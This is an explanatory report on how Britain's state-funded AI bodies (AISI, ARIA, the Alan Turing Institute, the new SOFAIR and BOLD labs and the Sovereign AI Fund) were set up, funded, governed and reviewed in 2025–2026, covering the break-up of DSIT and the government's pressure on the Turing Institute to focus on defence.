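# Britain's public AI research labs in 2025 and 2026: how state-funded AI institutes are set up, governed and evaluated

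## What is a public AI lab, and which ones does Britain have?

A public AI lab is an organisation that does or funds AI research with government money, for a purpose the government has broadly set. Britain had six main ones at the end of 2026, and the government was planning a seventh. They are small beside the companies that build the best-known AI systems. Mike Dixon, a Liberal Democrat peer, told the House of Lords in July 2026 that the leading companies would spend about £500 billion on AI that year. Britain as a whole would spend roughly 0.3% of that, or some £1.5 billion, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*.

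Sums of that size are too small for Britain to train models that rival those of the largest companies, and its public labs do other work. One tests companies' models for dangers. Others look for cheaper ways to build AI, fund speculative science, or apply AI to defence. Another invests in start-ups and does no research of its own, so it is only loosely a lab.

### Five forms

Three questions separate the forms a public lab can take: who employs the researchers, who can close the body, and who sets its agenda.

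A unit inside a ministry gives ministers the most control. One example is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, and which was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) until July 2026. Its staff work directly for the government, and ministers can rename, redirect or close it without a vote in Parliament. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute started in 2023 as the AI Foundation Model Taskforce, according to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's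 declared outside interests*, an official register for its chair.

An arm's-length agency has its own board and staff, and ministers fund it but do not run it. Parliament created the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) through an Act of 2022, so a minister cannot abolish it by announcement. ARIA's programme directors choose what to fund, and most of the scientists they fund are still employed by universities and companies. Legal independence from ministers does not protect an agency from ties to industry. In September 2026 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asked how the government would safeguard ARIA's independence after its chair, Matt Clifford, took a lobbying role at the AI company Anthropic.

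The Alan Turing Institute, founded in 2015, is Britain's national institute for data science and AI. It is a charity that employs its own staff and answers to trustees, and ministers cannot simply close it. But it depends on public grants, and ministers who influence those grants can press it to change its agenda. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, directed the institute to turn towards national defence, as Times Higher Education reported in *UK’s AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The institute then planned deeper partnerships with the defence and security services, according to Computer Weekly.

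Academics in a university consortium keep their university jobs while a grant pays for the joint project. The lab closes when the grant ends unless a funder renews it. The bidders write the research plan within the terms of the funder's call. Britain announced two such labs in June 2026, SOFAIR under University College London (UCL) and BOLD under Oxford. David Barber, who leads SOFAIR, wants to produce open-source models and move away from the similar designs that underlie most current systems. BOLD is looking for more efficient ways to build AI. In DSIT's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, Jakob Foerster, the Oxford academic who presented BOLD, said Britain "cannot win the global AI race simply by trying to outspend" the largest companies.

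A public investment fund employs investors, while the researchers work for the companies it funds. Ministers choose the fund's priority fields and can close it. Britain's example is the Sovereign AI Fund. Baroness Lloyd, then a technology minister, told the Lords in June 2026 that it would support early-stage British start-ups in strategically important parts of AI, including infrastructure and computing power, according to parliamentary records republished by Parallel Parliament (2026). The fund belongs to the Sovereign AI Unit, which DSIT set up in 2025 under the venture capitalist James Wise, according to the OECD's *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026).

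The table gives each body's position at the end of 2026. DSIT backed all six existing bodies until July 2026. BIST is the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which took over research funding. EPSRC is the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research.

| Body | Form | Start | Sponsor | Money | Purpose |
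|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Unit inside a ministry | 2023, as a taskforce | Cabinet Office | Part of its department's running budget | Tests advanced AI models and researches their risks |
| The Turing | Charity on public grants | 2015 | BIST, through UKRI | Public grants, chiefly from EPSRC | National institute for data science and AI, with a growing emphasis on defence |
| ARIA | Arm's-length agency | 2023, under an Act of 2022 | BIST | Yearly grant from its sponsor | Funds high-risk, long-shot research |
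| SOFAIR | University consortium led by UCL | Announced June 2026 | BIST, through EPSRC | Shares up to £60m over six years with BOLD | Open-source models on new designs |
| BOLD | University consortium led by Oxford | Announced June 2026 | BIST, through EPSRC | Shares up to £60m over six years with SOFAIR | More efficient and open ways to build AI |
| Sovereign AI Fund | Public investment fund | April 2026; its unit dates from 2025 | BIST | Up to £500m | Invests in early-stage British AI companies |
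| AI Biosecurity Lab | Planned | Not yet open | – | – | Research on AI and biological threats |

These sums are not directly comparable. EPSRC is funding SOFAIR and BOLD over six years, as Saran (2026) reported in *Oxford and UCL labs receive £60m AI funding boost*, so the two labs together receive at most £10 million a year, plus public computing time. The £500 million for the Sovereign AI Unit, which the minister Kanishka Narayan confirmed in a written answer on Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Unit* (2025) page, is a maximum. Some of it buys shares, which, unlike research grants, could one day return money to the Treasury.

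### From the Treasury to the lab

The Treasury agrees each department's total funding at a spending review. For the four financial years from 2026/27 to 2029/30, the government committed more than £86 billion to research and innovation. DSIT's settlement was £58.5 billion, according to an answer by the minister Feryal Clark on Parallel Parliament's *Department for Science, Innovation & Technology Alert Sample*. UKRI's allocation was £38.6 billion, according to Times Higher Education's *Patrick Vallance and Liz Kendall leave DSIT roles in reshuffle*.

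The Treasury appoints the permanent secretary, the department's most senior civil servant, as its principal accounting officer, who is legally responsible for how the department spends its money and must answer for it personally to Parliament. DSIT (2025) described in a July 2025 statement how this responsibility passes down to the department's arm's-length bodies. The permanent secretary sends each body's chief executive a letter that sets a budget and the limits of the chief executive's authority. The chief executive also becomes an accounting officer, under an independent board. The department's sponsor team, a small group of civil servants, agrees the body's remit in a framework document and monitors its performance. The National Audit Office, which works for Parliament, audits the accounts and can investigate value for money.

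DSIT distributes most of its grant money through its arm's-length bodies, which handed out £11.5 billion of its grant budget of about £12.9 billion in 2024/25. For grants the department makes itself, a special internal board has had to approve any with a lifetime cost above £10 million since April 2025, and an investment committee decides on those above £40 million.

SOFAIR's money goes from the Treasury to the department, then to UKRI and its research council EPSRC, and finally to UCL, which pays the researchers. AISI's money stays within the department, which lets ministers act fast and leaves nobody between them and the scientists.

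British governments have long followed the Haldane principle, under which ministers decide how much to spend on research and set broad priorities, while experts choose which proposals to fund. It is named after Richard Haldane, who chaired a committee on the organisation of government in 1918. The Higher Education and Research Act 2017, which set up UKRI, wrote a version of the principle into law.

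The competition that led to SOFAIR and BOLD is an example of the principle in practice. In March 2026 the government chose the subject, fundamental research on flaws such as hallucination and unreliable memory, and offered up to £40 million over six years for what was then a single lab. It left the judging to a panel of fellow researchers, according to DSIT's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*. The panel's chair, Raia Hadsell, was a vice president of research at Google DeepMind and also one of DSIT's "AI ambassadors". Her roles don't show that the panel judged badly, but her position with DSIT made the separation between ministers and experts less clear than the convention implies.

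MPs have also asked where that line falls. On 8 July 2026, according to the Commons science committee's transcript, committee member Daniel Zeichner pressed the then technology secretary, Liz Kendall, on her part in funding changes at the Science and Technology Facilities Council, another section of UKRI. The principle covers only some of the public labs. It protects research grants such as those for SOFAIR and BOLD, but AISI does the government's own work, so ministers can legitimately tell it what to study. The Sovereign AI Fund makes investments, which academic reviewers do not judge.

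### The abolition of DSIT

Two weeks after Zeichner put his question, Kendall's department, DSIT, no longer existed. Rishi Sunak had created it in February 2023 from parts of the business and culture ministries, and Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, broke it up in his first days in office. Ball (2026) observed in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that few of Burnham's announced priorities, which were the cost of living, power for the regions and social care, had much to do with technology. Angela Smith, the leader of the House of Lords, set out the changes in a written statement on 21 July, according to Markson (2026) in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*.

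Three ministries took over the department's work. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government, became responsible for AI strategy, the use of AI in public services and AISI. The business department, which became BIST, took on science and innovation. The culture department took on telecoms, online safety and the Government Digital Service, which builds the state's websites and digital tools. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), a fact sheet of 22 July, is the official account. Some sources place AISI in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The two descriptions are compatible because that office houses the core of the Cabinet Office along with the prime minister's own staff.

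Burnham also created an AI Taskforce in the new office and promoted Narayan, the AI minister, to attend cabinet, with posts in both the Cabinet Office and BIST. Patrick Vallance, who had just stepped down as science minister at DSIT, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister, according to Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*.

Accounts differ on who controls the Sovereign AI Fund. Raconteur, a business magazine, reported that BIST and the Cabinet Office share its governance. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* placed the fund in BIST alone. The fact sheet does not mention it. The best evidence is an answer in the Lords in July by Baroness Anderson, a Cabinet Office minister, who said the Sovereign AI Unit was moving to BIST, as Computer Weekly reported. The idea of shared control probably arose because Narayan, the minister most closely concerned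 with AI, holds a joint post in both departments.

How much the change disrupted each lab depended largely on how it was set up. The prime minister moved AISI's staff to a new ministry. ARIA kept its board and statute but gained a new sponsor. SOFAIR and BOLD researchers stayed where they were, and their grants still ran through EPSRC. The Turing's trustees remained in charge.

### The arguments over it

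Ministers defended the break-up as a way to bring science closer to the economy. The Cabinet Office argued in the fact sheet that technology and innovation "are not separate sectors of our economy" and belong in the departments that can use them. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that joining research to business and trade would help turn British inventions into products, according to City AM. Anderson assured peers that UKRI's £9.22 billion budget would continue. Verdict, a technology news site, argued that a powerful cabinet minister may win more money for science than the head of a small specialist ministry.

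Critics expect science to lose that contest inside the new department. Ben Johnson, a former adviser at DSIT, told City AM that science would have to compete with workers' rights, steel and industrial strategy, and would not "get a look-in". Times Higher Education's *Loss of DSIT opens door to ‘fundamental policy redesign’* (2026) puts DSIT's spending at about £14 billion a year and the business department's at about £4 billion, so research will make up most of what BIST spends. But Johnson was concerned about ministers' attention, and a large budget that flows automatically to UKRI can get very little of it.

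The fullest criticism came from the Institute for Government, a think tank. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop called the change a mistake. She conceded that DSIT had struggled at first to influence other departments, but argued that it had just got through the upheaval of being set up and that Burnham could have backed it more strongly. She also thought the AI brief now made less sense, because the AI minister works across two departments and neither contains the Government Digital Service or the government's AI incubator, which builds AI tools for public services. She added that moving AI to the centre might not speed up its adoption, since the digital service had struggled to modernise government when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

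Dunlop warned that new computer systems, aligning salaries and lost working time can cost hundreds of millions of pounds. Raconteur cited a lower institute estimate of at least £15 million in upfront costs for each new department. Burnham enlarged existing departments instead of creating a new one, which may reduce the upfront cost, but staff still have to change systems and managers. The Commons science committee found that moving the digital service into DSIT in July 2024 caused operational delays. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, cited that finding as an argument against the new upheaval in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*.

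The main danger for AISI is losing staff. Raconteur reported that Ian Hogarth, its chair, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. The institute needs specialists whom AI companies also want to hire, and a change of employer is a natural time for them to leave. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer, told the Lords that a reorganisation of this kind takes 12 months, which he equated to three generations of the most capable AI models. However, AISI moved as a whole and is now closer to the prime minister, under an AI minister who already knew its work from DSIT. That may give its findings more weight in government, provided the staff stay.

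The transfer ran late. In early August Onwurah was still asking ministers to confirm which teams would go where, according to Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026). On 10 September, more than seven weeks after the announcement, the government wrote to her committee that it had still not decided where to put a small number of policy areas and corporate functions, and that it expected to place them by the end of the month. It also confirmed that the Cabinet Office leads on overall AI strategy while BIST keeps AI growth, innovation and infrastructure, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026).

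## How did one planned fundamental research lab become two?

UKRI published its first AI strategy on 19 February 2026, and eleven days later it opened the competition that led to SOFAIR and BOLD. The strategy put £1.6 billion into AI over four years, more than UKRI planned to spend on any other area, according to its launch statement. Two months earlier, Times Higher Education's *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025) had reported that AI spending was due to rise to almost £400 million a year by 2030. Some of the £1.6 billion pays for work that UKRI does on DSIT's behalf, and the final allocations depended on delivery plans, according to National Technology News' *UKRI commits £1.6bn in first AI strategy*. UKRI's examples of projects included up to £137 million for AI in science, up to £250 million for public cloud computing and £36 million for a Cambridge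 supercomputer, all of which the government had already announced.

UKRI sorted its plans into six priority areas: developing the technology itself, using AI in research, skills, adoption by businesses and public services, responsible AI, and data and computing infrastructure. The lab competition falls under the first. In that area, UKRI wants Britain to lead the world by 2031 in a handful of fields, including AI that can explain its outputs, AI that keeps a person involved in its decisions, and AI that runs on local devices instead of in distant data centres. It also wants to attract "frontier labs, multinational investment and private capital".

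EPSRC repeated the line about investment almost word for word in the competition's aims but left out the list of fields. Bidders could propose any novel fundamental research that did not duplicate the work of companies' labs.

### The call

Universities had to register for the competition by 16 March, according to UKRI's *Fundamental AI Research Lab Intent to Apply* (2026), and submit their bids by 31 March. EPSRC planned interviews for 16 and 17 April and a grant start date of 1 May. A timetable this short helps anyone who hears early. In UKRI's *Equality Impact Assessment Form* (2026), EPSRC officials recorded that they had told the council's "strategic framework" universities a week before publication, once DSIT had confirmed the funding. Cambridge gave its own researchers until 11 March to express an interest, according to C2D3's *EPSRC Fundamental AI Research Lab call*. The EPSRC officials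 accepted that the schedule would disadvantage some applicants, including those caring for children or relatives, but went ahead because of the "required strategic timescales".

Under UKRI's call for bids, *Fundamental AI Research Lab*, any research organisation eligible for EPSRC grants could apply if its consortium included a body that awards degrees. Companies could not bid alone. Each organisation could lead only one bid, and each researcher could appear on only one. Lead organisations had to show a record of world-leading fundamental research, their own AI strategy and an ability to attract industrial partners. In practice, these requirements limited lead bidders to a few large universities. A lead organisation could still join other bids, so UCL and Oxford each lead one lab and belong to the other.

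The written application was short for a grant of this size. Bidders had four pages for their vision and approach and 2,000 words for the team, and assessors gave these two parts the most weight. The training environment and the host university's support came next, followed by costs, ethics, outside partnerships and plans for doctoral students. Each bidder then sent up to four people to an interview, including a senior university leader. The panel, chaired by Hadsell of Google DeepMind, made recommendations to EPSRC, which made the decision and reserved the right to consider "the strategic context" as well as quality.

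DSIT had no formal vote and ministers did not choose the science, but EPSRC could share the applications with the department. The winner had to meet both bodies at least once a month while setting up the lab, and then give DSIT a place on an advisory board that meets quarterly. EPSRC sits on the leadership board.

### Where £60 million comes from

British research grants are based on a project's full economic cost, which includes a share of the university's buildings, administration and academic staff time as well as direct spending. EPSRC normally pays 80% and the university pays the rest. The call capped the full cost of the first 18 months at £7.5 million, of which EPSRC would pay up to £6 million and the university up to £1.5 million. A separate six-year grant of up to £1.9 million covers the whole cost of training at least ten doctoral students. The two grants total up to £7.9 million,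 which UKRI rounds to £8 million.

EPSRC would release the rest of the money only if the lab passed a review, called a stage gate, after about six months. The lab could then receive a five-year grant with a full cost of up to £40 million, of which EPSRC would pay £32 million. Total public funding was therefore about £40 million, and the universities would have to contribute up to £9.5 million.

EPSRC had said it would make a single award, but on 23 June 2026 it announced two and raised the total to as much as £60 million. UKRI said the change reflected "the significant opportunity identified through this programme", and DSIT gave much the same reason. Neither body disclosed in its announcement how many bids had come in, how the panel had ranked them or who had proposed a second lab. Most likely, the panel saw two strong bids and EPSRC found extra money to avoid losing one. Kedar Pandya, an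 executive director at EPSRC, later called BOLD a "once-in-a-decade opportunity" in a statement in the University of Oxford's *British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) Festival launches*. He was speaking at the launch of a project EPSRC had just funded, so his praise is weak evidence of how the panel judged it.

| EPSRC's money | One lab, as planned in March 2026 | Each of two labs, from June 2026 |
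|---|---|---|
| First research grant, 18 months | £6m | About £6m |
| Doctoral training grant, six years | £1.9m | About £2m |
| Research grant after the stage gate, five years | Up to £32m | Up to £22m |
| Total over six years | Up to £40m | Up to £30m |
| Average per year | £6.7m | £5m |

The labs' funding is nominally equal. UKRI is giving each about £8 million at first. BOLD could then receive a further £22 million, according to the University of Oxford's job advert *BOLD Fellow* (2026), and Ntumba's *Imperial joins Oxford and UCL in BOLD* also puts the lab's funding at £30 million. That leaves up to £30 million for SOFAIR. These are maximums, however, and EPSRC could still divide the remaining £44 million unevenly after the stage gate.

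Each lab can expect a quarter less than the single lab would have received, and the whole cut comes after the review. The first research grant is worth £4 million a year. Under the original plan, that would have risen to £6.4 million a year from 2027, but with two labs it rises only to £4.4 million, so a lab that wants to expand will need money from elsewhere. Doctoral training did better, because each lab has its own grant and the minimum number of students doubled to twenty.

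The call also offered 3 million GPU hours on the national pool of public supercomputers for the first 18 months, and the equivalent of 2 million a year after that. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip that most AI runs on.) BOLD has the full 3 million hours on Isambard, one of those supercomputers. The June announcements gave no separate figure for SOFAIR, though DSIT valued the computing power for the two labs at tens of millions of pounds. The government can reschedule the labs' work when it needs the machines for a national crisis or other priorities.

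### Two alternatives to scaling up

Companies build most leading AI models in the same way. They train a very large neural network, usually of a type called a transformer, on a vast collection of text and images, then train it further on particular tasks. Nearly all of this training relies on backpropagation. The computer compares the network's output with the desired one, works backwards through the layers to calculate how much each of the network's internal numbers, or weights, contributed to the error, and adjusts them. It has to keep intermediate results from every layer in memory until the backward pass reaches them. When a network is spread across thousands of chips, the chips must also exchange data constantly, so companies train their largest models in huge data centres.

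The British Open-ended Learning and Discovery Lab (BOLD) has three research strands, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford to host new UK AI Research Lab*. In the first, researchers will look for ways to train networks without backpropagation that need less memory, energy and computing power. If they succeed, people could train models on smaller machines, or on many machines in different places. Researchers have proposed such alternatives for decades, but backpropagation has remained the standard. In the second strand, the lab will train AI to work with people, for example as a "co-scientist" that helps a research team generate and test hypotheses. The third concerns robots, which have to learn from little data with the limited computing power they carry.

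The "open-ended" in the name refers to an older argument. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (2022), Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette argued that large models had become good at learning from whatever data they received, so the harder problem was now finding the right data, which they called exploration. Tim Rocktäschel is now one of BOLD's leaders. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) extends the idea, arguing that a system able to surpass people must keep inventing things as human societies do, whereas language models learned from large, static collections of data. Companies' models have become much better at research since then, so the argument no longer gives much reason to expect that scaling up will stall. BOLD's case now rests more on cost and openness.

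SOFAIR, the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab, focuses mainly on network design. Its researchers want to rethink architectures, training methods and the systems that spread a model across many machines, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers join landmark UK Initiative to build next-generation open-source AI*. They start from three weaknesses of current models: unreliable reasoning, poor estimates of their own uncertainty, and outputs that are hard to explain. Barber blames such faults partly on the similarity of current designs. The team includes neuroscientists, computer scientists, mathematicians and statisticians, and some of its new architectures will draw on how the human brain combines different kinds of thinking.

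The lab also wants its models to run on widely available hardware, which DSIT said could include ordinary consumer computers. To test its ideas, it is building an open-source model that handles several types of data, such as text and images. Oxford described this as a "frontier" model, which normally means one of the most capable in the world. SOFAIR could not realistically match the largest models on its budget, but a smaller model would still be useful for comparing a new design with a transformer of the same size.

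SOFAIR built on the Generative AI Hub, a network that Barber already ran and that EPSRC had funded since 2024. Niven reports in *David Barber to lead national research lab to make AI more accessible* that Barber credited the hub with greatly strengthening the bid. Many of the hub's members joined the lab. BOLD has likewise merged five existing research groups at Oxford, UCL and Imperial College London. Both labs could therefore begin work quickly, but some of this research would probably have gone ahead without the new money.

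Both teams are looking for training methods that need less computing power, and both plan to release their models openly. Having two labs protects the funder against the failure of any one idea, since a disappointing result on backpropagation would not damage SOFAIR's work on architectures. But each lab has less money than a single lab would to test a promising idea at a larger scale.

### The stage gate

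EPSRC added the stage gate mainly to save time. Its officials said in the equality assessment that this later review allowed a simpler first application for what would otherwise be a large research programme. The first round would test the bidders' vision and ability to lead. The review would then examine partnerships, equality and diversity, and the social risks of the research in more depth. Each lab must submit a full proposal for an expert panel to assess, probably with an interview.

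No result was public in early December 2026. In June, UKRI had described the review as an autumn assessment, but under the call's timetable EPSRC aims to confirm the outcome by the start of February 2027, and the five-year grants start that May. The work also seems to have begun late. The post described in University of Oxford's *Senior Programme Manager* (2026) runs until 14 December 2027, which suggests that BOLD's 18-month grant began in mid-June rather than on 1 May. Six months from then would be mid-December.

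A panel can't learn much about fundamental research after six months. BOLD accepted applications for its senior fellowships until 15 September, so most of the people it hired will barely have started by the review. The panel will mostly be judging plans, partners and recruitment, which may be enough to identify a badly run lab but not to tell whether the central scientific idea works. Longer reviews are likely at about three and five years.

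The gate also affects whom the labs can hire. EPSRC timed it so that staff on fixed-term contracts would have at least six months' notice if funding stopped, and it guaranteed the doctoral grant for the full six years whatever the outcome. But a lab with only 18 months of guaranteed funding struggles to offer long contracts. BOLD advertised up to 12 fellowships of 12 months each, with salaries of up to £84,663, and was exploring whether it could extend them.

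Having two labs may make the gate stricter. Turning down a single lab would have ended the programme EPSRC had announced a year before. With two, EPSRC can stop one and keep the other, or give more to the stronger one. Stopping either would still be awkward, because ministers have presented both as national projects.

### Whether £5 million a year can matter

The £500 billion that Dixon cited for the leading companies' spending in 2026 is 100,000 times what either lab can expect in a year. That ratio exaggerates the labs' disadvantage, because they do not have to build data centres or serve customers. They need enough good researchers to produce new ideas and enough computing power to test them.

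BOLD's founders say it has more than 80 people across the three universities, most of whom were in post before the grant. £5 million would cover 59 salaries at the top of the fellows' scale, before pensions, taxes and overheads, so the grant can pay for a few dozen more people at most. Attracting them is harder. In ELLIS's *BOLD Fellow in London / Oxford* (2026), BOLD invited applications from researchers at the companies' own labs, but they would have to accept a one-year post in return for full academic freedom.

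Computing power is a tighter limit. Three million GPU hours over 18 months equals about 230 chips running day and night. BOLD's target is the equivalent of 5,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, or roughly 22 times as many. The lab hopes to close the gap with help from industry. The chipmaker AMD plans to provide up to £5 million of support over BOLD's first 18 months, according to ITPro's *AMD pledges support for Oxford frontier AI research lab*. That would nearly match EPSRC's research grant for the same period, but AMD has signed only a memorandum of understanding. Nvidia is also a partner, and companies including the games developer Iconic and the lender Lendable are paying for doctoral students.

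EPSRC expects each lab to attract substantial matching funds and to be moving towards supporting itself by the end of the award. The risk is that partners' interests start to influence the research, and that a lab meant to pursue ideas that companies neglect ends up depending on companies to test them. AMD, for example, wants to work with BOLD on AMD's open software for AI chips, which competes with Nvidia's.

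It is also unclear how much companies neglect these ideas. When Jiang and colleagues made their case for exploration in 2022, Jiang worked at Meta and Grefenstette at the AI company Cohere, while both also held posts at UCL. The public labs' clearer advantage is that they intend to publish their findings. BOLD has promised to release its training software, model weights, benchmarks and evaluation data, which would let a university or a small firm build on its work without paying a large provider.

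Open publication also limits what Britain can keep for itself. If BOLD finds a cheaper way to train models, the companies with the most chips can adopt it at once and will probably be the first to use it at full scale. British users would still benefit from cheaper AI, but they would be less likely to gain the independence from a few large suppliers that Barber and ministers have promised, unless the new methods also work well on the modest hardware SOFAIR is designing for.

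## Why was the Alan Turing Institute told to change?

Peter Kyle told the Alan Turing Institute in July 2025 to put defence first, but he had no legal power to make it do so. Its trustees set its strategy and appoint its chief executive, and charity law requires them to act in the charity's interests. Kyle's influence came from government funding. The institute had an income of £45 million in the year to March 2024, most of it from the government, according to Civil Society's *Commission assesses restructure concerns at Alan Turing Institute*. EPSRC had also awarded it £100 million of core funding over five years from 2024.

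That grant averages £20 million a year, equal to about 44% of the institute's 2023/24 income, and covers things other funders seldom pay for, including the executive team, rent, IT, legal work and part of the research. A company that commissions a project from the Turing assumes the institute will still be there to deliver it. Anyone who can put the core grant in doubt can therefore threaten the whole institute.

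### The five-year review

EPSRC and a group of leading universities set up the institute in 2015 as a joint venture. Their agreement involved the trustees in day-to-day decisions and gave each of them a veto. The founding universities later stopped contributing to core costs but kept their strong position on the board.

UKRI reviews all the institutes it funds. It reviewed the Turing between May and December 2023, and EPSRC published the results in April 2024 as the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute*. Nick Jennings, a computer scientist, chaired a panel of six outside members and one EPSRC adviser, with EPSRC staff as its secretariat. The panel judged the quality of the research, the strategy, the management, and what the institute added to work going on elsewhere. It read the institute's documents and interviewed its staff and partners, as well as academics, officials, businesses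 and foreign experts. UKRI's auditors separately examined the institute's governance and spending.

The panel praised the science. Two of its examples were projects that a single university could not easily have done. In Project Bluebird, the institute worked with the air traffic service NATS on an AI system that could control a section of airspace in live trials. The other was a health data lab, run with the Royal Statistical Society, that brought experts together to answer the government's questions about COVID-19.

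But some academics told the panel that other Turing programmes duplicated university work, and that the institute competed with them for grants. Other interviewees disagreed. The panel concluded that the vetoes had slowed decisions and over-represented the founding universities. It also struggled to work out how the institute had spent its core funding, and it received no financial projections for the next five years. The panel partly blamed EPSRC, which had recently renewed the core grant one year at a time and so made long-term planning risky.

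The panel recommended at least £15 million a year for five years, on four conditions: a new governance structure, a clearer account of the strategy, a plan for carrying it out and a financial plan. The government had already promised £100 million in its spring Budget, according to Research Live (2024). Jean Innes, the institute's chief executive, responded that it had "significantly updated and streamlined" its constitution.

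The Alan Turing Institute (2023) built its Turing 2.0 strategy around three "grand challenges": defence and national security, the environment, and health. The panel supported all three and thought they gave the institute a tighter focus than before, but it was concerned that the strategy did not explain which existing projects would stop.

### Kyle's letter

Fifteen months later, Kyle asked the institute to narrow its focus much further. The BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence* (2025) quotes his letter to Doug Gurr, the chair of trustees, which urged the institute to "reform itself further to prioritise its defence, national security and sovereign capabilities". Sovereign capabilities are technologies that Britain can build and run without depending on foreign suppliers. According to Computer Weekly, Kyle wrote that work outside defence would have to be "reoriented"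 to support the new priority.

Kyle also suggested changing the leadership and made future government funding conditional on the institute following his plans, according to National Technology News' *Tech minister tells Turing Institute to 'shift focus towards defence and security'*. The core grant comes through UKRI and EPSRC, so he was bypassing both bodies. He named a field without choosing projects, as the Haldane principle allows, but demanding that the institute reorient everything outside that field came close to deciding which projects would end.

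Kyle wrote that he wanted the institute to do research that companies and individual universities could not or would not do, which was also how the five-year review panel judged whether a national institute was useful. The panel had wanted five years of secure funding so that the Turing could plan, but Kyle put future funding in question. Civil Society reported that he expected the reforms to reduce the institute's dependence on the state from 2026/27. Reducing that dependence is hard to combine with a turn to defence, because the government is the main customer for security research.

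Innes and Gurr replied on 15 August 2025 that the institute would "step up" its defence, security and sovereign work, according to Times Higher Education's *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (2025). The Stack, a technology news site, reported that they called this a duty "at this time of national need". Defence was already one of the institute's three grand challenges, so they could agree without abandoning their published strategy. The trustees could have refused, but that would have put the grant that paid the rent at risk.

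Kyle left the technology department in a reshuffle in September 2025. According to Parallel Parliament's *Alan Turing Institute* (2025), Patrick Vallance, then science minister, told the Lords on 18 September that the government would keep working with UKRI to deliver what Kyle had asked for. He said the institute had made progress but still had to move from a broad set of projects to a more focused model.

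By January 2026 the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new direction, according to Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute fellowship programme boosted by $1m from Meta*. Researchers did not lose all 78 projects, since some had finished and others continued elsewhere. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site and a weaker source, reported that about a quarter of projects were closed or transferred.

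The trustees had made defence the priority, but the institute still did plenty of work in other areas. Its October 2025 programme covered health and the environment as well as defence and security (Claridge, 2025, *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme*). Meta-supported fellowships placed AI specialists in public services, and one project aimed to help councils decide which infrastructure to repair first by analysing images and video.

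### The staff dispute

Many staff had fallen out with the leadership before Kyle wrote his letter. More than 90 of them complained to the board in 2024 during a cost-cutting programme that included redundancies, according to Charity Times' *Charity Commission considers complaint from Alan Turing Institute whistleblowers*. An independent investigation of an earlier whistleblowing complaint to UKRI found no concerns. By summer 2025 the institute had warned about 50 of its more than 400 employees that they might lose their jobs.

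In August 2025 whistleblowers complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales. They accused the institute's leadership of misusing public funds, overseeing a "toxic internal culture" and failing in the charity's mission. They also said that Kyle's threat to the £100 million had brought the institute close to collapse. Gurr said in October that there was "no substance" to a number of the accusations, according to the BBC's *Turing AI Institute boss denies accusations of 'toxic internal culture'*.

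The Charity Commission opened a compliance case, according to Civil Society's *Alan Turing Institute CEO resigns amid government pressure* (2025). Such a case examines whether trustees are meeting their legal duties, not the quality of the research. The Commission closed the case in March 2026 after giving the trustees formal advice that reminded them of those duties, and it planned to keep monitoring the charity's governance, according to AcademicJobs. This outcome is mild, and it does not mean the Commission accepted the whistleblowers' account.

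Innes announced on 4 September 2025 that she would step down, saying it was the "right time for new leadership", according to Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* (2025). Employees then called for a complete change of leadership. Kyle also wanted new leaders, but because he thought the existing ones had moved too slowly towards defence, while many staff objected to how they ran the institute. Mark Girolami, the chief scientist, became acting chief executive.

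Gurr left in early April 2026 to become permanent chair of the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's competition regulator, according to *Institut AI Unggulan Inggris Didesak Reformasi Strategis Usai Dinilai Kurang Efektif* (2026), a summary of Guardian reporting in the Indonesian newspaper JawaPos. Within days, UKRI published the most critical official judgement so far.

### The midterm review

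UKRI set out to assess whether the Turing was delivering the "focus, performance and strategic contribution" expected of a national institute. The panel again found clear evidence of scientific excellence. But it concluded that overall strategic alignment and value for money were "not yet satisfactory", according to UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute*. UKRI called the review independent, though its announcement did not name the panel or describe its evidence.

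The five-year panel had backed the institute's three challenges, but in July 2025 the government changed what the institute was supposed to align with, and by 2026 UKRI was judging it by a different standard. An institute that followed the strategy approved in 2024 would have scored badly two years later. The first recommendation was close to Kyle's own demand, so it is weak evidence that outside experts independently reached the same view.

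The criticism of value for money dates back to 2023, when the first panel could not trace how the institute used its core grant and made a monitored financial plan a condition of further money. In 2026, two years into a £100 million grant, the second panel was still asking the Turing and EPSRC to agree on how to measure value for money. EPSRC shares responsibility for that delay because the first panel had told it to set clear expectations for the grant.

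The panel made five recommendations. UKRI asked the institute to produce a plan and a set of "critical success factors" by September 2026 for independent assessors to examine. The table shows the position in early December 2026, when there was no public account of progress on each recommendation.

| Recommendation, April 2026 | Known action |
|---|---|
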